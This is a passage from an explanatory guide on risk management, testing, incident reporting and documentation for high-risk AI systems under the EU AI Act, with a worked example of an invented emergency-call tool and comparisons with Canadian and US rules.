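Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because nobody has to know the right answers. Banks have long used the population stability index for this in credit scoring:

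PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of cases in category i in the test data, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 20% of applicants in the test were under 30, 50% were from 30 to 50 and 30% were older, and the shares are now 35%, 45% and 20%. The index is about 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 calls for a closer look and one above 0.25 is a major shift. A low value doesn't rule out a decline in performance, since the system can get worse while its inputs look the same.

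To detect that, someone has to check answers, including some for cases the system did not flag. Suppose an office re-examines 100 random unflagged claims a month, and the share with a missed error doubles from 2% to 4%. In one month, the office would find about four errors instead of two, which could easily be chance. Over a year, it would find about 48 instead of 24, and a difference that large is almost certainly not chance. Monitoring rare errors is therefore slow, and a provider that needs an earlier warning has to check more cases. The provider should also compare results between groups, because Amsterdam's reversal would not have shown up in an overall error rate.

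The plan should state what triggers a new assessment. Obvious triggers are an error rate above its limit, a new version of the model, a move to another region and a cluster of similar complaints. A change in the surrounding work can matter just as much, such as an office halving the time caseworkers have for each flag. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of the system requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements. Drift alone does not require one, because it does not modify the system. The provider must still update its risk assessment with what monitoring reveals, and correct the system if it no longer meets the requirements.

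### Reporting serious incidents

Serious incidents require a report to the authorities as well as a new assessment. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A system that unlawfully discriminates can therefore cause a reportable incident without injuring anyone.

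The provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident or reasonably likely did. Bluenote Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the general limit as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and two days for the most urgent cases, which include disruption of critical infrastructure. For a death, the limit is ten days. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

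For providers that already report incidents under other EU laws with equivalent duties, the AI Act only requires reports about their Annex III systems when fundamental-rights obligations are breached. This avoids duplicate reports about injuries while still covering the breaches that other laws are most likely to leave out.

Breaches of rights are harder to recognise than injuries. Suppose a city ran a system like Smart Check under the Act and found that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. No single applicant's file would reveal this gap, and the provider would have to decide whether it was unlawful, justified or due to chance. It is also unclear whether the 15 days would start when an analyst first sees the gap, when a larger sample confirms it, or when a lawyer concludes that it is unlawful. Waiting for the lawyer could delay a report by months. A cautious provider would record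 when it first suspected a breach and send an initial report once a breach seemed reasonably likely.

The Commission's guidance, which is meant to address such questions, was due by 2 August 2025 but is late. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft and a template on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. According to the Latvian central bank's page, Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the draft covers how to assess whether a system caused an incident and when a provider becomes aware of one. The bank still listed it as a draft after the Digital Omnibus had passed, and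 no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The reporting duty starts at the same time as the other high-risk duties. Even after it starts, a provider that never compares results between groups will find few rights breaches to report. Authorities should therefore treat a lack of reports as a good sign only if the provider's monitoring plan could have detected a breach.

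## Choosing mitigations and judging the remaining risk

Once testing and monitoring have shown which risks are too high, the provider has to choose measures to reduce them and decide when the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The order of preference

Article 9(5) of the AI Act puts design measures first, then controls, then information and training. The table gives an example of each for a safety risk and a rights risk.

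| Measure | Safety risk: software suggests too much insulin | Rights risk: software wrongly accuses a student of cheating in an online exam |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The software cannot suggest a dose above a fixed maximum | The software compares answers and ignores how a student looks or moves |
| Control | A nurse has to confirm any dose much larger than the last one | A teacher checks each flag and hears the student before imposing a penalty |
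| Information and training | The instructions list the patients for whom the software is unreliable | Teachers learn that two students may share an error because they used the same textbook |

Article 9 at least puts design before controls, because it reserves controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. VDE, however, reads the article as setting no priority among measures and attributes the ranking to the draft standard *AI Risk Management*, which does contain one in Clause 9.

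Warnings come last because they work only if someone reads them, remembers them at the right moment and has time to act on them. A maximum dose, by contrast, protects every patient, even when the nurse is tired or busy. The people at risk may never see a warning. For example, a university receives the instructions for exam software, but its students do not. Warnings also make it easy to blame the user for a fault that the provider could have removed.

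Design also has limits. Software with a maximum dose setting can still suggest a smaller dose that is too much for a particular patient, and a provider can only design out hazards it has thought of. Most high-risk systems therefore need all three kinds of measures.

### Three tests for "enough"

A provider can almost always do a little more, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose a company that makes warehouse robots could add a sensor that would prevent one serious injury every ten years on average. If the company values preventing such an injury at €1 million, the sensor is worth €100,000 a year. It costs €250,000 a year. An ordinary cost–benefit test would reject it, but the main tests in safety regulation may not:

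- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the company must add the sensor unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. There is no fixed ratio. If the company treated anything up to three times the benefit as proportionate, it would have to add this sensor.
- As far as possible: the company must add the sensor because it can. On a strict reading, the cost is irrelevant.
- State of the art: the company must add the sensor if good practice in the industry includes one.

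### The dispute over the Act's wording

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, drawing on experience with medical devices. EU law also requires makers of medical devices to reduce risks as far as possible, but only until further reduction would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. For example, an electrosurgical tool would be safer at very low power but would no longer work. The Commission's proposal did not include this limit.

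The Commission had already interpreted the phrase strictly in 2010, when it objected to the medical-device standard ISO 14971 for treating "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then clarified that there was no room for economic considerations in Europe. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a rule that leads companies to hide how they weigh costs is a poor basis for trustworthy AI.

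Certifiers now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a device maker has reduced risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI and objected that "state of the art" was vague. It could mean the most cautious approach that technology allows, or just what companies usually do. *AI Risk Management* leans towards usual practice, since a note in the draft describes the state of the art as what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". This makes the test easier to apply, but also lets leading companies influence the level of protection through what they do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced it would "recalibrate" the AI risk it was willing to accept so as not to fall behind OpenAI.

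They preferred a test of reasonableness like the one in negligence law, which considers the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the activity's usefulness. They also suggested ALARP as a compromise, because it favours safety when costs and benefits are close. They acknowledged the strong objection that a provider saves money by judging leniently. In response, they proposed involving affected groups and having a regulator with political legitimacy issue detailed guidance. The Commission does not yet seem to have issued its guidance on risk management, so the objection still stands.

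The final Act replaces "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's proposed wording, "as far as technically feasible". Other changes also suggest a standard of reasonableness. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* explains that Article 9 now covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate, and that it calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing measures. However, the legislature did not adopt Parliament's proposal to weigh measures against the system's benefits, and the Act does not define "acceptable".

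*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act*, a later Cambridge University Press article, argues that the Act's final text amounts to a duty to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this reading, a provider must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to what it achieves. The duty grows as technology improves, so a bias that nobody can remove today may become unacceptable once there is a practical way to remove it. If even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk, the provider should not release the system.

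Some legal scholars would go further and allow an ordinary cost–benefit test. But Ebers doubts that the Act lets a provider offset a system's risks against its usefulness, because the Act's rules on high-risk systems contain little about benefits.

The ALARP reading fits the words "reasonably" and "appropriate balance", and it gives providers a point at which they can stop adding measures. It is less convincing for design measures, because "technically feasible" refers to what technology can do, not what it costs. A court could decide that high costs excuse a provider from adding another control but not from making a feasible design change. Until the Court of Justice rules on this, the safest course for a provider is to reject a measure because of its cost only when that cost is obviously disproportionate, and to show its figures.

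The draft standard lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable but sets requirements for how it decides. Clause 4.4 contains general requirements for acceptance criteria and separate processes for individual risks and for the overall risk. Management is responsible for the policy behind the criteria, so engineers should not have to decide alone how many missed diagnoses are tolerable.

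### Whether a cost test can apply to rights

StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technical standards, notes that there are many methods for defining acceptable risks to health and safety but a lack of methods for other risks. The principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) cannot simply fill that gap for fundamental rights.

Weighing the cost of a mitigation against the risk it reduces works reasonably well when the provider is trying to prevent an accident, such as a leak of medical records. EU law already takes cost into account in some of these cases. The GDPR lists implementation cost among the factors an organisation considers when choosing security measures. Employers must also adapt a workplace for a disabled employee unless this would be a disproportionate burden.

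Cost is a much weaker argument when the interference is part of how the system works. Suppose a public university films students in their bedrooms during online exams, and holding the exams in a hall would cost €40,000 more. An ALARP calculation would compare the €40,000 with the harm of filming. Under the Charter's necessity test, the university has to ask whether a hall would prevent cheating equally well with less intrusion. If it would, filming is hard to justify, even if it is much cheaper. In *Schönheit* (2003), the Court of Justice held that budgetary considerations could not justify sex discrimination.

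Cost can still affect which alternatives are realistic. A university with students in 60 countries may be unable to provide exam halls for all of them. The two tests serve different purposes, and a provider should apply the necessity test first. If the practice passes, ALARP can help the provider decide how much to spend on reducing mistakes, such as false accusations of cheating.

### Evidence on human oversight

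Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers also tend to rely on oversight when they cannot fix the system itself, but experiments suggest that people often fail to correct a system's errors.

#### The EU experiment on discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. It first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could choose how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other data, and the "fair"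 models left out both.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Part of their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

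The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. Advice from the fair models removed that preference. The generic models strongly favoured men, and their advice led the professionals to discriminate against women. The fair models did not remove bias by nationality.

Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. A human overseer can therefore fail to correct a system's bias and also add their own.

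The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, though participants were playing for a few euros and were not accountable to a real applicant or employer. It also supports putting design changes before warnings, because removing gender from the model's data eliminated the gender bias in people's decisions, while a warning combined with human review did not.

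In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Telling staff to "use your judgment" may therefore achieve little if their employer rewards speed or expects them to agree with the system.

#### Over-reliance in medicine

Wrong advice can lead medical experts into mistakes they would not otherwise make. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

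| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated and wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the figures do not measure how often a real product misleads radiologists. The results still show that a qualified reviewer who sees the AI's answer first is not an independent check.

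Average accuracy can hide over-reliance on AI because the benefit of correct advice can offset the harm of wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. According to the same review, explaining the AI's output does not consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

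How a system presents its output may matter more than whether it explains that output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not produce this imbalance. A provider could apply this by having reviewers record their own view of a few key facts before seeing the system's recommendation.

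#### When oversight seems to help

The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of CVs for candidates, and since 2023 an AI tool has suggested 100 for each job. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares how often the AI and the recruiters selected women and men from the database for 58,765 jobs.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
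|---|---|
| AI alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the suggestions and also searched themselves | 0.85 |

The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the jobs in the last two rows may differ in other ways. The ratio also does not account for how many women and men were qualified for each job. The study therefore does not prove that AI made the recruiters fairer, but the recruiters' selections were clearly more balanced than the AI's.

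The working conditions may explain why this result is better than the EU experiment's. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, whereas the professionals in the experiment could see each applicant's gender. Jobindex's recruiters also had their own search tool and contacted about 23 people per job, so they did much more than approve or reject a suggestion.

A provider that relies on oversight should create similar conditions by giving overseers their own information, enough time and the authority to disagree. It should then measure what share of the system's errors they catch and use that figure in its risk calculation, rather than assume that a person will notice every error.

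### Side effects and the overall risk

A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. In the EU experiment, leaving out gender and nationality reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%. A bank that left them out might discriminate less but refuse more people who would have repaid. A stricter match threshold in police facial recognition reduced false matches but produced fewer leads.

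Some measures make a risk harder to detect. In 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender, so that recruiters could not take it into account. When Kaya and Bogers later checked for gender bias, they had to infer many people's gender from their first names. The method was accurate for nearly all the names it could classify, but names do not reveal traits such as disability. A provider that wants to hide a trait from users should consider keeping it in a separate, protected file for testing.

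Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the effects of their measures interact. In practice, after a change, a provider should repeat the tests for every hazard the change affects, not just the test the system failed. Clause 9 of *AI Risk Management* covers verifying each measure, evaluating the residual risk and checking that risk control is complete.

The provider must then judge the overall residual risk, the subject of clause 10. A provider could meet its limit for each hazard and still exceed its limit for the whole system, because small risks can add up. For example, if a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 2%.

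Risks to rights are harder to add up, and Mantelero's method for assessing them rejects a single overall score. A provider can still check whether several risks fall on the same people. Suppose a benefits system is slightly more likely to flag recent immigrants, sends its letters only in the national language and allows two weeks for an appeal. Each might be a moderate risk on its own, but together they could leave an innocent family without income or any real chance to object.

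### Choosing a mitigation for the emergency-call tool

The emergency-call tool missed 6 of the 60 cardiac arrests reported by second-language speakers in its test and 12 of the other 540. When the provider replays the calls with a lower alert threshold, the tool misses 2 in the first group and 9 in the second. However, false alarms rise from 3% to 5% of the 99,000 calls a year that do not concern a cardiac arrest. This adds 1,980 false alarms a year, raising the daily average from about eight to about 14. Dispatchers would see five false alarms for every correct alert instead of three.

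The outcome that matters for patients is whether the dispatcher recognises the arrest, and the Copenhagen trial allows a rough estimate of this. Of the arrests that the model flagged, Blomberg and colleagues found that dispatchers missed 6.9% when they saw the alert and 9.5% when they did not. For arrests that the emergency-call tool does not flag, the provider earlier guessed that dispatchers would miss 40% if they had come to rely on alerts and 25% if they worked without the tool.

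| Option | Arrests missed by dispatchers, second-language speakers (of 100 a year) | Arrests missed by dispatchers, everyone else (of 900) | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current threshold | 10 | 69 | 2,970 |
| Lower the threshold | 8 | 67 | 4,950 |
| Send second-language calls to dispatchers without the tool | 11 | 69 | About 2,670 |
| Do not deploy the tool | 11 | 89 | 0 |

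In the first row, for example, the tool flags 90 of the 100 arrests among second-language speakers. Dispatchers miss about six of those 90 and four of the ten it does not flag.

#### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold gives the best result in the table, but only by about four arrests a year. The estimate assumes dispatchers would respond to alerts as well as before, despite the extra false alarms. If the false alarms led them to overlook one more in every 250 flagged arrests, the gain would disappear. The provider should therefore test the new threshold in simulated shifts as well as on recordings.

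False alarms can also harm other patients. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in the Copenhagen trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This is a good reason to keep the decision with the dispatcher.

#### Sending some calls to unaided dispatchers

Sending second-language speakers to dispatchers who work without the tool would probably not help them. The tool serves these callers worst, but it would still flag 90% of their cardiac arrests. Sending them elsewhere would also deny them a safety feature that everyone else gets, which could itself be discriminatory. Someone would also have to sort callers by accent within seconds, and would make mistakes.

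If the service could reliably identify second-language speakers, it could instead lower the threshold only for them. At the same false-alarm rates, this would add about 200 false alarms a year instead of 1,980. But it would treat callers differently because of how they speak, so the service would need legal advice first.

#### Retraining the model

Retraining on more accented speech addresses the cause. If it reduced the miss rate for second-language speakers to 2.2%, the rate for other callers, the tool would miss about two of their 100 arrests a year, with no increase in false alarms. But retraining takes time and needs many more recordings, the new model could perform worse for other callers, and the provider would have to repeat all its tests.

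The best plan is to lower the threshold now and retrain the model as soon as possible. Because retraining is technically feasible, the provider could hardly argue under Article 9(5) that a lower threshold and a warning to dispatchers were enough in the long term. The emergency service can also have dispatchers ask on every call whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, whatever the tool shows.

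#### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The tool still fails the 5% limit for second-language speakers. It missed 2 of 60 arrests, a rate of 3.3%, but with so few calls the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 10%. The provider also chose the new threshold after seeing how it performed on these calls, so 3.3% is probably too low. If the true miss rate is 3.3%, the provider would need roughly 500 new recordings of arrests reported by second-language speakers to have a reasonable chance of showing that the rate is below 5%. Until then, the provider's risk file should record that the tool has not met the limit for this group.

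#### The option not to deploy

Not deploying the tool also carries a risk. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first emergency call. In the rough estimate above, dispatchers would miss about 100 arrests a year without the tool and 75 with it set to the lower threshold. However, most of that difference comes from a trial result that was not statistically significant, so the real benefit could be close to zero, and the service would still get thousands of false alarms a year.

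If the provider can collect the new recordings within a few months, it should wait for the results before releasing the tool. If collecting them would take years, a supervised trial in one control room would be easier to defend, because delay might also lead to deaths. The provider would then have to disclose that the tool had not yet met its limit, and agree in advance which results would end the trial.

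## Recording the tests and the mitigations

The decision about the emergency-call tool's alert threshold rests on two test results, several rejected options and a limit that the tool has not yet met. An authority that examines the tool years later can judge the decision only if the provider wrote all of this down. For any risk, the authority should be able to find the test that measured it, the mitigation, the repeat test and the person who made the final decision. It should also be able to find what the provider did about any failed test.

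The provider can make this possible by numbering every hazard, test, measure and decision, and using those numbers throughout the file. It should also date each entry and keep old versions, because an outsider must be able to check that it set the threshold before seeing the result.

*AI Risk Management* defines verification as confirmation through "objective evidence", meaning data that support the existence or truth of something. The sentence "dispatchers have received training" is only a claim unless the record also includes evidence, such as an attendance list and the results of a simulated shift.

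### What Annex IV requires

The AI Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation in an annex. On testing and risk, the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires:

- the testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the test data;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", with an explanation of why the performance metrics suit the system;
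- the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- the system's accuracy for specific groups as well as overall;
- the foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- any trade-offs the provider made in choosing technical solutions;
- a detailed description of the risk management system.

The word "all" means a provider that tested five versions and released the fifth must also include the reports on the four that failed, which makes it harder to present a lucky pass as a typical result.

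The signatures identify who is responsible for a test report, but Annex IV does not require the provider to record who accepted the residual risk. It also does not expressly require a risk rating before and after each measure, or a review date. However, the documentation has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, and Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk of each hazard. A provider probably could not demonstrate that without an entry for each hazard.

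Providers that build on another company's model may be unable to fill in parts of the file. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for providers, and finds that gaps in the developer's disclosures can prevent them from collecting the evidence they need. The Act requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If the supplier still refuses to describe its training data, the provider should record the refusal and the tests it ran instead, because an inspector could not tell whether a blank field was a refusal or an oversight.

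### Four documents for different readers

| Document | Writer and main reader | What it would contain about second-language speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | The provider, for its own staff and reviewers | Every rating, test and decision about this group |
| Technical documentation | The provider, for authorities and outside assessors | The signed test reports, the group's miss rate and a description of how the provider manages risk |
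| Instructions for use | The provider, for the deployer | The group's miss rate and what dispatchers should do about it |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The deployer, for its own managers and the market surveillance authority | How many such callers the region has and how the control room protects them |

The term "risk management file" comes from the draft standard, which defines it as the set of records and other documents that risk management produces. The file can overlap heavily with the technical documentation, so a provider can have one refer to the other instead of copying material.

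Deployers do not automatically receive the technical documentation, so the instructions for use may be all they see. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to include the accuracy level the provider tested, the known circumstances that could affect it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could create risks to safety or rights. It requires performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". Including this information is clearly appropriate for the emergency-call tool, because the service cannot protect second-language speakers from a weakness it does not know about.

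The documents also have to be consistent with each other and with the provider's advertising, because the Act defines intended purpose partly by what promotional and sales material says. If a brochure promised reliable alerts "for every caller", the provider could hardly argue later that it had never meant the tool for people with strong accents.

### How long the evidence lasts

*Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same period applies to the documentation of its quality management system, the company-wide procedures that the standard EN 18286 covers. National law must specify what happens to the files if the provider goes bankrupt.

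The period runs from release, so a system used for 15 years could still be in use after the duty to keep its file ends. The automatic logs may disappear much sooner. The six-month minimum for deployers' logs also applies to logs a provider controls, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. Three years after release, an inspector might be able to read the provider's conclusions about a disputed call but not see what the tool did during it.

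A provider that uses sensitive personal data to find bias must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Labels that mark callers as second-language speakers may fall under this rule, because they can reveal ethnic origin. The provider would then have a test report on file for years after anyone could repeat the test. Before deleting the labels, the provider could have an independent reviewer rerun the analysis and sign the result. It should also keep the totals for each group, the definition of the group and the code that produced the figures.

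### A complete entry for the emergency-call tool

The names, dates and reference numbers in this entry are invented, like the tool.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Hazard 7, tool version 3.2, 4 December 2026 |
| Hazard | The model misreads accented speech and gives no alert during a cardiac arrest |
| People affected | Second-language speakers and the patients they call about: 10,000 calls and 100 arrests a year |
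| Interests at stake | Life and health; equal treatment under Article 21 of the Charter |
| Rating before | Severity very high (death or brain damage). Probability first guessed at 20 missed alerts per 100 arrests, revised to 10 after test 12. Not acceptable |
| Test and result | Test 12: 600 recorded calls, limit 5% with 95% confidence. Missed 6 of 60 arrests in this group (10%, upper bound 19%) and 12 of 540 others (2.2%, upper bound 3.6%). Failed for this group |
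| Options rejected | Keep the threshold: leaves avoidable misses. Send these calls to dispatchers without the tool: removes a useful aid. Lower the threshold for this group only: no reliable way to identify callers. Only warn dispatchers: retraining is feasible |
| Measures adopted | Lower the threshold for all calls; retrain on more accented speech; instruct dispatchers to ask on every call whether the patient is awake and breathing normally |
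| Side effect | False alarms rise from 2,970 to 4,950 a year |
| Rating after | Severity unchanged. Test 13, same calls with the lower threshold: missed 2 of 60 (3.3%, upper bound about 10%). Limit still not met |
| Remaining uncertainty | The provider chose the threshold on these calls, so 3.3% is probably too low. Nobody has tested how dispatchers respond to the extra false alarms. Listeners judged who was a second-language speaker and may have made mistakes |
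| Decision | No release until test 14, with about 500 new recordings of arrests reported by this group |
| Owner | Marta Lind, safety manager, who does not report to the development team |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or the region changes |

The entry is useful even though the tool failed, because it gives an outsider enough information to disagree with the provider. For example, a regulator might think that a supervised trial would be better than waiting, or that the provider gave up too quickly on a separate threshold for second-language speakers.

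A weak version of the same entry might look like this:

> The system may be less accurate for some accents, which would affect callers. This risk was rated medium before mitigation. In a test of 600 calls, the system detected 98% of cardiac arrests, which met the limit. The mitigations were to optimise the threshold and keep the dispatcher in control, and the remaining risk was rated low. The product team owns the risk, which is reviewed annually.

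The entry's factual statements are all defensible. With the lower threshold, the tool found 589 of the 600 arrests and met the limit for callers as a whole. But the average does not show that the tool failed to meet the limit for one group. The word "optimised" leaves out the 1,980 extra false alarms a year and the fact that the provider tuned the threshold on the same calls it then used to report results. The entry counts the dispatcher, who "remains in control", as a safeguard but gives no figure for how many of the tool's errors a dispatcher catches. Because the entry does not define "medium" and "low", nobody can check whether the risk fell. It also mentions no alternatives, so a reader cannot tell whether the provider considered retraining the model.

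The product team is a poor choice of owner because no individual has to answer for the decision and the team probably wants to release the tool. IAPP makes a similar point about deployers, who often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be a record of who the reviewer is, what that person can decide, what triggers an intervention and who takes over if the problem gets worse.

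### Safety cases

A risk file lists hazards one by one, which can make it hard to see whether the evidence as a whole supports releasing the system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft have them too. The AI Act does not require a safety case, but a provider can build one from the same records.

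The writer starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. For the emergency-call tool, the main claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe for second-language speakers when trained dispatchers use it in this region. Three smaller claims could support it:

- The tool misses at most 5% of these callers' cardiac arrests. The evidence would be test 14, which the provider has not yet run.
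- Dispatchers still respond to alerts despite the extra false alarms. The evidence would come from simulated shifts, also still to come.
- Dispatchers notice when the tool stops working. The evidence would be a test in which the provider cuts the connection during a busy shift.

Laying the argument out this way shows that it is incomplete. A critic can challenge the reasoning as well as the evidence. All three claims could be true and the tool could still be dangerous if dispatchers came to treat calls without an alert as less urgent. The provider would have to add a fourth claim about how dispatchers treat those calls, and test it.

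A safety case is also more flexible than a fixed checklist, which may not suit a new kind of system. The provider can choose the evidence, as long as it can explain why that evidence is enough.

The main criticism is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe.

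A British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though a safety case for the aircraft had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case was fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases".

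There is little controlled evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, and one badly made safety case does not prove that the method fails. Ordinary risk files are also open to confirmation bias, as the weak entry shows. A provider can counter this bias by asking someone outside the project to write the strongest argument against release, and keeping that argument in the file with a reply to each point.

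### Relief for smaller companies

The AI Act gives small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) some relief from paperwork, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended much of it to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, these are companies above the SME category with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Parliament and the Council argue that growing companies face administrative difficulties similar to those of SMEs and should not suddenly become subject to the full rules for large companies.

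The European Commission's *Article 11* lets both groups provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The Commission has to create the form, but the article sets no deadline, and no form seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the meantime, AESIA, the Spanish authority, has a guide to technical documentation with examples.

The quality management system must also be proportionate to the size of the organisation. An eight-person company might need only one page to explain who approves a new version. But the Act requires every provider to maintain "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed to comply, so small companies still have to run the tests, set thresholds in advance, judge the residual risk and keep the file for ten years.

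A shorter form therefore reduces writing time but not the cost of producing the evidence, which is much of the total cost. The company behind the emergency-call tool needs about 500 new recordings whether it has 20 employees or 2,000.

### Records in Canada, the United States and South Korea

#### Canada

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire for federal bodies that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to apply the safeguards for that level, publish the final results before the system goes live, and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

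The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, and added more detailed questions to the assessment. AI Today's *Hill Times*, a summary of a newspaper analysis, gave 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline and reported that hundreds of systems still needed an assessment.

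The Canadian system's main strength is publication, since much of the EU file is shared only between the provider and the authorities. But a published score can't replace test results, because readers can learn that a department considers its system moderately risky without learning how often the system makes mistakes about a particular group.

#### United States

OMB, the White House budget office, set out seven minimum practices for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 (2025). They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must:

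- test the system before use;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer human review and appeals, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment is stricter than Annex IV about who is responsible. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. That official must sign. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices has to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. Limited pilots are exempt.

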